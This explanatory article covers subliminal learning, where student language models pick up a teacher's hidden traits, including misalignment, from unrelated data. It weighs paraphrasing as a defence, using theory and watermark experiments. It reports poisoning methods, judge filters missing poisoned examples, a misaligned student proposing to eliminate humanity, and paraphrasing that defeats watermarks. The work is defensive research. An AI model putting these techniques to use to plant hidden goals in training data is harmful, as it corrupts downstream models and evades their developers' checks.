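# Paraphrasing Synthetic Training Data to Remove Hidden Statistical Signals

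## Hidden signals in synthetic training data and the idea of rewriting them away

Synthetic training data is text written by one language model, the teacher, and used to train another, the student. In 2025 researchers found that a student can pick up a teacher's dispositions, such as a fondness for an animal or a willingness to give harmful advice, from text that never mentions them. One proposed defence is to paraphrase the teacher's text before training the student on it.

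### Training one model on another's output

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To build a synthetic dataset, developers send a teacher model a large collection of prompts and save its answers. They then fine-tune a student model, usually one that already works, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the teacher's answer to each prompt more probable. Fine-tuning scores the student on the exact tokens in each answer, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing along with the content.

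Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, call it common and effective to finetune a student model on data generated by a teacher model, typically a more proficient one. Developers call this distillation when the aim is for the student to imitate the teacher. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes distillation as a way to produce cheaper versions of a model.

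Researchers also build open synthetic datasets because developers of strong open models mostly don't release their alignment data, the examples that teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. *PIKA* (2025) calls this secrecy a major obstacle to reproducing those models' results and offers a synthetic dataset as a substitute. The raw material is easy to find. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) took 250,333 real user instructions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had teacher models answer them. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open corpus generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles that covers all of a model's training without a web crawl. A synthetic dataset can be used to train any number of students, which spreads the cost of making it. But this reuse also means that one teacher's habits can reach many students,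 trained by people who never used the teacher.

### The owl experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that those habits include things nobody can see in the data. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, and most later studies copy its design. The team used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a GPT model from OpenAI that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, for number sequences, and it replied with strings such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed every reply that departed from a strict numerical format, so no words about owls could be included. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining numbers and asked it in many different wordings to name its favourite animal.

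The student named the teacher's favourite animal more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control tests whether fine-tuning on thousands of number lists changes a model's answers about animals for reasons unrelated to owls. The control student had the same kind of training, and its answers did not shift in this way.

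A trait is any disposition that can pass from teacher to student this way, whether a preference, a bias or something more harmful. Subliminal learning is when a student acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection to it.

The effect held for several animals and trees, and for teachers given their preference by fine-tuning instead of an instruction. It also held when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer). In the forum discussion of the work, however, Cloud and colleagues reported that they could not transmit "wealth seeking behavior". They also said that a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls might show a stronger preference for other birds too, so the transfer seems imprecise.

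The version of the experiment that drew the most attention used a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers on a wide range of subjects after fine-tuning. This teacher also produced only numbers, and the team removed those with bad associations, including 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. The student still became misaligned. Cloud and colleagues also tested chains of thought for mathematics problems, keeping only those that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. Students of the misaligned teacher again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student model in the study proposed eliminating humanity, in a reply reprinted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

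Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal and use it to write fine-tuning data that others would find useful. The goal could then pass to any model trained on that data from the same base model. He thought that accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

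Sharing a base model is an important condition for a trait to pass from teacher to student. A base model is the pretrained model from which developers make a teacher or a student, so two models that share one start from the same weights. Numbers generated by a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed the teacher's trait to a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits also didn't pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into tokens in the same way. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through training.

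Later work has reproduced the effect, but only under some conditions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reran the experiment on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b, with 10,000 number sequences and 50 test questions. They found the effect only under low-rank training (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) adds that in a Qwen student the effect weakens or disappears if the system prompt at testing differs from the one used in fine-tuning. This makes defences harder to test, because a trait may fail to appear after a rewrite either because the rewrite removed it or because the set-up would not have passed it on anyway. Distinguishing the two requires training another student on the unrewritten data in the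 same set-up.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also weakens the condition that teacher and student must share a base model. Its teacher models were told to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary instructions. Even after heavy filtering, training on data from Google's Gemma-3 shifted GPT-4.1 towards the target. The shared-base-model condition therefore holds well for number sequences but less well for natural prose.

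### Why content filters miss the signal

Developers already filter synthetic data, for example by searching for keywords or asking another language model to judge each example. Both methods look at what an example means, and a list of three-digit numbers has no meaning related to owls. If the lists carry the trait at all, they carry it in how often the teacher picks one token over another across thousands of lists, each unremarkable on its own. A pattern in word or token choice that is not part of the text's meaning is a non-semantic signal. Blank and colleagues trace this signal to a shift in the teacher's internal activations that slightly biases its choices even on unrelated subjects.

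Cloud and colleagues searched the data for signs of the trait that a filter could catch. They prompted language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the trait would appear, and read many samples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Alex Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that had generated the numbers could not pick out the trait-linked ones better than chance.

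Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected that the filtering had left some meaningful references in the data. But the trait failed to transfer between different base models. Any competent model could pick up a leftover hint about owls, so Qwen2.5 should have learned from it too. This reply is strong for numbers but much weaker for the prose of Draganov and colleagues, where the trait did cross between model families. They suspect that subtle patterns of wording and framing carry associations common to many models, so some of what passes in prose may be closer to meaning than the word "non-semantic" suggests. Even so, filters did no better with prose. A judge model that had been told the target and the exact method of the attack flagged fewer than 6% of the poisoned examples.

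### Replacing the wording

Rewriting the data might remove a hidden signal even if a filter cannot find it, because the teacher's choice of words carries the trait, while the data's value lies mostly in what the words convey. A second model, the rewriter, can restate each of the teacher's answers in its own words. The student then trains on the rewritten answers, which should no longer contain the teacher's small preferences among tokens.

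Readers almost immediately thought of rewriting the data to remove the signal. In a comment on the forum version of Cloud and colleagues' summary, a self-described hobbyist proposed taking code generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls and changing only the variable names and white space. A student model trained on the altered code could then be compared with one trained on the original.

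Rewriting is appealing partly because it treats every answer alike and so requires no knowledge of the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, write that all existing defences require such knowledge, and they propose a method that avoids this by working on the student's weights. If rewriting worked, it could also be used without access to the teacher, for example by someone who has downloaded a dataset of uncertain origin.

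Paraphrasing has two obvious difficulties. First, it cannot be applied to number sequences, the medium in which the effect is best established, because "285" has no synonym and changing it changes the data. It can be applied only to text whose meaning can be expressed in more than one way, such as prose, code and written reasoning. Second, the rewriter is itself a language model with its own habits. Its wording replaces the teacher's, so any signal carried by wording may now come from the rewriter instead.

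### Three operations under one name

Papers on subliminal learning use "paraphrasing" for three different operations. To see how they differ, suppose a teacher model that prefers owls receives the prompt "Why does bread rise?" and answers, "Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off gas, which puffs it up."

Prompt rewording changes the question but not the answer. For example, the student might train on the reworded question "What makes bread rise?" followed by the teacher's original sentence about yeast, so every token it learns to produce is still the teacher's. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses "paraphrasing" in this sense. Such an experiment can show how far the transfer of a trait depends on the student seeing the same prompts as the teacher.

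In response rewriting, a separate model keeps the question and replaces the answer. For example, a model with no instruction about owls turns the teacher's sentence into "Bread rises because yeast converts sugar to gas, and the gas inflates the dough." Proponents of paraphrasing intend this kind of rewriting. Draganov and colleagues, who list paraphrasing among their defences, used GPT-5.1-mini to rewrite every answer in the dataset, so their experiment is direct evidence on whether a trait survives when the teacher's wording is replaced.

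In response rewriting by a model that carries the trait, the owl-loving model paraphrases text that someone else wrote. Given "Yeast produces gas that makes dough expand", it might return "The gas that yeast gives off is what makes dough swell." Neither sentence has anything to do with owls, but the owl-loving model chose the words of the second. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, built their datasets this way to test whether a faithful paraphrase can put a trait into text that did not have it. They found that students picked up the rewriter's preference for some animals.

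Because the operations test different things, a result about one is poor evidence about another. Yanagisawa and colleagues report that their own method, which penalizes early drift from the base model, outperforms paraphrasing, and that students trained on paraphrased data often acquire the trait anyway. Their paraphrasing left the teacher's answers unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewriting those answers would work. Someone who reads only the abstract will miss this and conclude that rewriting the data does not work.

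The same paper cites Gisler and colleagues as one of its sources for treating paraphrasing as a mitigation, and describes their finding as transfer that can "persist through faithful paraphrases". But in that study the preference entered during paraphrasing rather than persisting through it. The original sentences came from a different model that had no instruction to love any animal. The paper's other source, a study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, is another case of prompt rewording. As Gisler and colleagues describe it, transfer weakened when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's.

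### A signal whose shape is known

Even the right kind of rewriting is hard to evaluate with planted traits, because nobody can tell which tokens in a paragraph carry the liking for owls. The only test is to train a student model on the rewritten data and question it. Subliminal learning is fragile, so the result also depends on the base model, the training method, the test prompt, and the particular animal.

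Watermarks can avoid this problem. A watermark is a deliberate bias in a model's choice of tokens. A secret key determines the bias, and readers do not ordinarily notice it. Anyone who has the key can use a statistical test to measure how strong the bias is in a text.

Like the owl signal, a watermark lies in the choice of tokens and not in the meaning of the text, which is the similarity that matters for rewriting. A commenter in the forum discussion made the same comparison, calling the patterns behind subliminal learning "akin to LLM watermarking". But a watermark's designers know its signal exactly, so they can measure how much of it a rewrite removed without training a student model. Engineers also design a watermark to be detectable, and reading it takes a key, whereas picking up a trait takes a shared base model, at least for number sequences. Erasing a watermark therefore shows that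 a rewriter can break up one known pattern of token choices, but not whether it can break up a trait's unknown pattern as easily.

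## What the theory predicts a rewrite can remove

Some conclusions about rewriting follow from how the rewritten text is produced, so they hold whatever form a trait's signal takes. Others depend on what carries the trait from teacher to student, and researchers have proposed several explanations that partly conflict.

### The information argument

Call the teacher's trait T, its response Y and the rewritten response Y′. The trait influences the teacher as it writes Y. The rewriter then produces Y′ from Y and the prompt, without access to T. Information theory treats this as a chain, T → Y → Y′, and a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies to every such chain:

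I(T; Y′) ≤ I(T; Y)

The mutual information I(T; Y) measures how much reading the response Y reduces uncertainty about the teacher's trait T. Rewriting can preserve or destroy this information, but it can't add any.

The theory gives a stronger result if the rewriter works only from the meaning of the response. Suppose one program turns each answer into a list of facts, and a separate model writes new prose from the list without access to the answer. If M is the meaning, the chain becomes T → Y → M → Y′, and the rewritten text can contain no more information about the trait than M does. If M is also independent of the trait, the rewritten text contains no information about it. The rewritten data would then have exactly the same statistics whether or not the teacher has a preference for owls.

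Real rewriting falls short of this ideal in two ways. First, the meaning of a text can correlate with the trait. An owl-loving teacher asked for a short story may set it in a forest at night slightly more often than a neutral teacher would, and a faithful rewriter has to keep that setting. Paraphrasing the meaning more faithfully preserves more of this correlation. Second, some of the original wording can survive, because rewriters work from the text itself and copy names, technical terms, numbers and often whole phrases.

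The inequality limits only the information Y′ carries about the teacher, so it does not cover traits that the rewriter adds. The chain no longer holds if the owl-loving teacher rewrites its own answers, because T then influences Y′ directly.

A student could in principle learn a trait more easily from a text that holds less information about it, if that information is in a more learnable form. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no information but makes the message readable. There is no particular reason to expect paraphrasing to have this effect, but the possibility means that the inequality alone can't guarantee a weaker trait in the student.

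### A worked example

Suppose a trait has a single effect on a teacher's prose. Where either "begin" or "start" would do, the teacher writes "begin" 60% of the time, and a neutral teacher writes it 50% of the time. The rewriter keeps the original word a quarter of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between the two. The rate of "begin" in the rewritten data is then

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 50% = 52.5%

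so the bias falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

Whether anyone could still detect the bias after rewriting depends on the amount of data. Over 10,000 occurrences, an even choice between the two words has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 0.5 percentage points. Rewriting reduces the teacher's bias from 20 standard errors to 5, but chance would produce a deviation of 5 standard errors or more in fewer than one in a million datasets.

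A rewriter that copies a fraction c of the teacher's choices multiplies the bias in them by c. An observer then needs 1/c² times as many occurrences to detect the bias equally clearly. If the rewriter copies a quarter of the choices, for example, the observer needs sixteen times as many. Large datasets can contain enough occurrences to reveal even a small bias. With a million, a rewriter that copied only 1% of the teacher's choices would still leave a bias of two standard errors, which is about the smallest a test can detect.

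The rewriter may also have its own preference. If it picks "begin" only 30% of the time when it isn't copying, the rewritten data use "begin" 37.5% of the time after the biased teacher and 35% after a neutral one. The teacher's bias still adds 2.5 points, but the rewriter shifts the overall rate much more, and the student learns from that overall rate.

A perfectly faithful rewrite doesn't reduce a bias in meaning. If the trait leads the teacher to set 6% of its stories at night instead of 5%, 6% of the rewritten stories will still be set at night.

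A bias is easiest to detect with a statistical test that looks for one known word pair. A student model does not run such a test, and what it learns from a faint bias depends on how the biased word choices connect to the trait inside the model.

### Shared starting weights

The most general account of that connection is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. As Egan and colleagues state it, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent (the weight adjustment used in training) on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about.

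Let θ be the starting weights that the teacher and student share, and let the teacher's weights be θ + δ for some small change δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The inputs affect only J, so training on either number lists or questions about bread moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, leaves it where it was.

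The derivation also shows why the base model matters, since teacher and student have the same J only if they have the same weights. But the theorem covers a single small step, and real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. An overlap above zero may also be too small to change any answer. In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction and had the same weights as the student, so strictly there was no δ for the student to move along.

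The experiments match the theorem most closely in networks much simpler than language models. Blank and colleagues recount that Cloud and colleagues saw a trait pass between such networks after a single step of plain gradient descent. In language models, Egan and colleagues obtained subliminal learning on seven new tasks unrelated to the trait, which fits a mechanism that doesn't depend on content.

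When a model rewrites the teacher's responses, the student learns to imitate the rewriter, so the pull towards the teacher remains only where the rewriter copied the teacher's text. But if the rewriter is a fine-tuned version of the student's base model, then by the same algebra, training pulls the student towards the rewriter and whatever traits it has. The theorem makes no prediction for a rewriter from an unrelated base model.

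### Particular tokens

The theorem doesn't identify which parts of the text matter. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes that specific tokens matter. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal representation has only a few thousand dimensions, so some tokens have to share directions. Raising the probability of one then raises the probability of the others, and the paper calls such tokens entangled. On this account, the instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl", which slightly raises the probability of an entangled number such as "087", so that number appears slightly more often than usual in the teacher's lists. A student that learns to produce the number more often also becomes more likely to say "owl".

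They tested the link without any fine-tuning, by telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a certain number. When the number was 23, the share of answers naming the cat as favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for ordinary subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals. Each animal's entangled numbers also tended to be more common in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals. They also stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%. Transfer of the owl preference fell from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens carry only part of the signal.

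Several findings suggest that entanglement is not the whole explanation. In the forum discussion of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, a commenter pointed to an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that shuffled the numbers within each response, or across all responses, before training the student. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, yet it drastically reduced transfer, so most of the effect depends on where numbers appear in a sequence. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, though it sometimes would if training had merely made the word "cat" more probable. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that subliminal learning persisted after they excluded entangled tokens from training.

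Schrodi and colleagues attribute the signal to divergence tokens instead. These occur at positions where a teacher with the trait and a teacher without it have different most likely next tokens. After "412, 533," for example, an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one would usually continue with the same number, but at a few positions they would choose different ones. In the key test, the researchers masked these positions, so the student still read the tokens but its training score ignored them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mostly removed the transfer, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that masking eliminated it.

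A sampling result from the same LoRA study helps separate the two accounts. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always produced its most likely token. Improbable tokens never appear under that setting, so they can't have carried the preference. The trait can affect the text only by changing which token is most likely, and the tokens where this happens are by definition divergence tokens. A preference for eagles, however, transferred better when the teacher sampled more randomly, so the relative importance of improbable tokens and divergence tokens seems to differ by trait.

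Both accounts suggest that rewriting responses should weaken the signal, since a rewriter without the trait replaces many of the tokens that carry it with its own choices. They differ on what happens to the words the rewriter copies. If an entangled word carries the signal in any context, the surviving signal is proportional to the copying rate, as in the example of "begin" and "start". If context matters as much as the rearrangement experiment indicates, a copied word in a new sentence may no longer be evidence of the trait, and less of the signal would survive than the copying rate implies. Light editing is unlikely to work under either account. Divergence tokens are rare and look like any others, so an editor who changes one word in ten will miss about nine-tenths of them.

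### A direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues object that these accounts locate the signal but don't explain how it produces a preference. Their own account uses steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that shift its behaviour when added to them. To find the teacher's vector, they measured the difference between the model's activations with the cat-loving instruction and with a neutral one, and averaged it over many prompts about numbers.

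They then replaced the instruction with the vector, adding it to the teacher's activations, and the teacher wrote number lists that passed on the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Fine-tuning gave the student a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, and cancelling it removed more than half of the preference. The same pattern held when the teacher wrote code and when it paraphrased existing text.

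The account also predicts which traits can pass. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well each animal's vector steered the untrained model and, separately, how well the preference for that animal passed through number lists. In Qwen, the two measures had a correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model at all, and none of those preferences passed.

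One explanation for why traits stay within a model family is that adding a vector has two effects. It makes cat-related words more likely, as it would in any model, and it shifts unrelated choices in ways specific to that model's weights. Filters remove the cat-related words but leave the other shifts, and only a student with the same weights can fit those by learning the same vector. In a test with Qwen and OLMo (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI), adding a trait's vector to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with the same trait had written.

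Amjith and colleagues found a similar vector with a different method. They took a model that handles both text and images and trained it on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal, colour or pattern. The student's representations of unrelated images shifted towards the trait, and adding one constant vector to the original model reproduced that shift but overshot it. They also found that the topic can pass from teacher to student without the attitude. Students of a cat-hating teacher named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The attitude mattered more for crimson, which was the favourite colour in 65% of answers from students whose teacher loved it and 3% from students whose teacher hated it.

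*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* partly contradicts Blank and colleagues, who found a close match for instructed teachers as well as steered ones. Its abstract reports that students of steered teachers imitated the steering vector, but students of teachers that had only an instruction did not. The abstract also reports that adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student increased transfer, by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. Since this noise has no meaning, the result supports the view that much of the signal lies in arbitrary details of the weights. Blank and colleagues themselves say that their vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

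If the steering account is right, rewriting responses should remove only part of the signal. A rewriter that runs without the vector won't reproduce its model-specific effects, so these should largely disappear with the teacher's wording. Effects that any model would share, such as a slightly warmer tone whenever pets come up, are part of the meaning, and a faithful rewriter keeps them. The paraphrasing instruction also shifts the rewriter's own activations. Blank and colleagues found that students learned even random vectors, which caused no recognisable trait, from a steered teacher's number lists. Rewritten text may therefore always carry some imprint of the rewriter, though usually a harmless one.

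### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the probabilities a model gives to whole responses and make no claim about its internals. Their hypothesis is that the probability of a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s follows a simple rule:

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a list of the same length that describes the prompt and response, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. About 10,000 entries are enough for a good approximation. The effect of the instruction "You really love owls" is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction), and every training example points slightly along or against it.

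Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), from a talk by co-author Abhishek Shetty, explain what this implies for training. Fine-tuning moves the model roughly in the direction of the sum of all its examples. If each of 10,000 examples leans towards owls by a tiny amount, the sum leans by 10,000 times that amount, while unrelated variation largely cancels out. A number list from a teacher instructed to love owls leans this way on average because the teacher was more likely to write it with the instruction than without it.

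The theory's strongest prediction is that a student can acquire a trait from data that no teacher with the trait wrote. Aden-Ali and colleagues took ordinary preference datasets, which pair a better and a worse response to the same prompt. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to show the trait would strengthen a model's preference for the better response, then trained a student on the highest-scoring pairs. In one case, the instruction was to answer in Spanish, and the student did so even though the data contained no Spanish. The method also produced students that preferred certain animals or took on the persona of an evil ruler.

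The selection also worked across model families, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes the contrast with ordinary subliminal learning. The log-linear theory assumes that different models have roughly the same ψ, so a signal should cross between them, but Blank and colleagues say number lists fail to cross because models differ. Both can be right if ψ has a part that all models share, which is close to meaning, and a part specific to each model. Selected human answers would then carry mostly the shared part, and number lists mostly the model-specific part.

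This account is the least favourable to rewriting. Paraphrasing replaces ψ(p, r) with ψ(p, r′), and whatever the two share survives. If an answer leans towards a trait because of its wording, paraphrasing should remove most of the lean. If it leans because of its subject, its examples or the points it makes, every faithful paraphrase leans the same way, and the sum over the dataset grows as before. When the signal comes from which answers someone selected, as in these experiments, rewriting the answers doesn't undo the selection.

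A November 2026 experiment tests the extreme case, in which there is no teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) took 19,990 prompts asking for lists of numbers and filled in the replies with Python's random number generator. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the full dataset. For each number in the replies, they then estimated how far training on it would push the model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same data but masked the numbers that pushed hardest against that animal.

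The model named the elephant in 17% of answers before training, and in 80% after training with the most anti-elephant 27% of numbers masked. The rate for the cat rose from 2% to 54% and for the wolf from 4% to 45%, while the rate for the polar bear barely changed. Masking the pro-elephant numbers instead cut the elephant's rate to about zero, and masking numbers at random changed almost nothing.

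Uniform random numbers contain no information about any animal. The preference came entirely from the choice of which numbers to train on, and that choice was made using this model's weights. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with a different random seed or data order. So nobody could draw up a general list of suspicious numbers for a rewriter to avoid.

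They also tested whether a few numbers produced the preference, as the divergence-token account would suggest. They ranked all the numbers by their estimated effect and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the ten groups, which suggests many small contributions. The experiment shows that a preference can come from a diffuse signal, which takes a thorough rewrite to remove. It doesn't refute Schrodi and colleagues, because a teacher's data may concentrate the signal in a way that random numbers don't.

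Selection also occurs during rewriting. A developer may discard paraphrases that a judge model rates as unfaithful, and the judge's preferences could enter the data through the paraphrases that remain. Random selection appears safe, judging by the random masks, but nobody has measured how much bias an ordinary quality filter adds.

### How the student is trained

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the outcome more to the training method than to the data. LoRA restricts fine-tuning to a small number of directions in each weight matrix, and that number is its rank. The study found that transfer was weak at very low and high ranks and strongest in between, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight freely, produced no transfer. If this explanation were complete, a developer could prevent transfer by avoiding LoRA and wouldn't need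 to rewrite the data.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) overturned the earlier study's conclusion. That study used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest-rank students acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. With 500,000 lists, however, the fully fine-tuned student and students of every rank tested acquired the preference strongly.

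The number of different examples mattered more than the amount of training. High-rank students trained for forty passes over 10,000 lists showed less of the trait than students trained for two passes over 25,800 lists. Blank and colleagues had found that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that scales the step separately for each weight, but Feng and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent from 100,000 different lists. Repeating 10,000 lists for the same number of steps did not produce transfer.

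Their explanation is that a student can fit a small dataset by memorising it, but fits a large one more easily by learning the rule behind it. The simplest rule behind a cat-loving teacher's numbers, they argue, includes the love of cats. Constraints such as low rank also favour simple rules. The team reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently, so the figures are near the upper end of what each set-up can produce.

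Any claim that a rewrite succeeded should therefore state the dataset size. A rewrite that weakens the signal in each example might prevent a student from picking up the trait from 10,000 examples but fail to prevent it with 500,000. Feng and colleagues did not test rewritten data, but their result follows the same pattern as the "begin" and "start" example, where more occurrences made up for a smaller bias.

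They also show that a direct question can miss a trait. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

### Data with little wording to change

All of these predictions assume that the text has wording the rewriter can change. Number lists have none, so they cannot meet the condition that made the information argument strong, which is that the text's meaning is independent of the trait.

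Rearranging the numbers is the closest equivalent to paraphrasing them, and it weakened transfer in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues. But it is harmless only when their order doesn't matter, as with random lists. Rearranging the steps of a calculation or the readings from a sensor would ruin the data. Asking another model for new numbers would completely remove the teacher's signal, along with everything else the teacher contributed.

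Code gives a rewriter more freedom, because it can rename variables, rephrase comments and change the layout without altering what a program does. It has to keep the programming language's syntax and the names of library functions, and a cautious rewriter will also keep the algorithm and the order of operations. Blank and colleagues passed on a preference for cats through code after removing every sample that contained the word "cat" and screening the rest with a judge model. They did not determine how much of the signal was in names and comments, which a rewriter could change, and how much was in the structure. Rewriting the structure as well would remove more but could introduce bugs, some of which automated tests can catch.

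Fixed-format answers, such as multiple-choice letters, category labels and yes-or-no verdicts, resemble numbers because the format allows no synonyms. If a trait makes the teacher choose B slightly more often when it is unsure, the rewritten dataset will contain the same excess of Bs. In structured records, such as forms with named fields, a rewriter can rephrase free-text descriptions but has to copy dates, codes and field names.

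The copying rate c roughly measures the difference. A rewriter that must keep 90% of the teacher's choices would reduce the 60% rate of "begin" only to 59%, which is still 18 standard errors above 50% over 10,000 occurrences. Written reasoning for mathematics problems contains both kinds of text. A rewriter can change the sentences between the equations almost completely, but it must keep the equations and the final answer as the teacher wrote them.

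## Watermark experiments on rewritten text

In the "begin" and "start" example, the fraction of the teacher's word choices that the rewriter copied determined how much bias survived. Watermarks let researchers measure how much bias survives in real rewritten text.

### The green-list watermark

Many of the experiments use a watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a hash function turns the preceding token (and, in the private version, a secret key) into a number, and the same input always gives the same number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The watermark adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's scores for the green tokens, and the model picks a token using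 the new scores. The next position gets new lists because its preceding token is different.

The watermark's bonus often determines which word the model picks when several would fit, but it has almost no effect when only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The signal is therefore mostly in places where the model had a choice of words, which is also where a rewriter has the most freedom.

A detector needs the text and the hash rule but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Text written without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and the score measures the excess in standard errors:

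z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if z is above 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In one test, a small model wrote passages of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. Rounding to 160 gives z = 60/√50, or about 8.5.

Suppose a model without the watermark rewrites such a passage at the same length, and a quarter of the new tokens are carried over from the original along with the token before each. These 50 tokens keep the green rate of 80%, so 40 of them are green. The other 150 are green half the time, which adds 75. The total is 115 and z is about 2.1. The detector no longer flags the passage, although a quarter of the excess green tokens remain.

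### Why one changed word affects the next

The example counts pairs of tokens because a green token reliably stays green only if the token before it is also unchanged. If each word in "Yeast feeds on sugar" is one token and a rewriter changes "feeds" to "lives", the new word is green only by chance. "On" has not changed, but the detector now builds its green list from "lives" instead of "feeds", so "on" is also green only by chance. "Sugar" still follows "on", so it is unaffected.

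A rewriter that keeps a random half of the words therefore keeps only a quarter of the pairs. Some versions of the watermark hash several preceding tokens, which makes the rule harder to work out from the text. If the hash uses four, a token and all four before it have to survive, and only about 3% of such runs would. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a trade-off, since longer contexts give better text but a single replaced word can break the signal. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) instead uses one fixed green list at every position, and proves that this version is twice as robust to edits as the original.

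It isn't clear whether a trait is more like the fixed list or the hashed lists. It would behave like the fixed list if entangled tokens carry it, and like the hashed lists if it depends on context. The fixed list is the more cautious comparison for a developer worried about traits, because more of its signal survives paraphrasing.

### Rewriting strength and meaning

A rewriter can remove more of a watermark by changing more of the text, but this risks changing the meaning. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) measured both effects. They built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model, and trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. One setting controls how many words it changes, and another controls how much it reorders the content.

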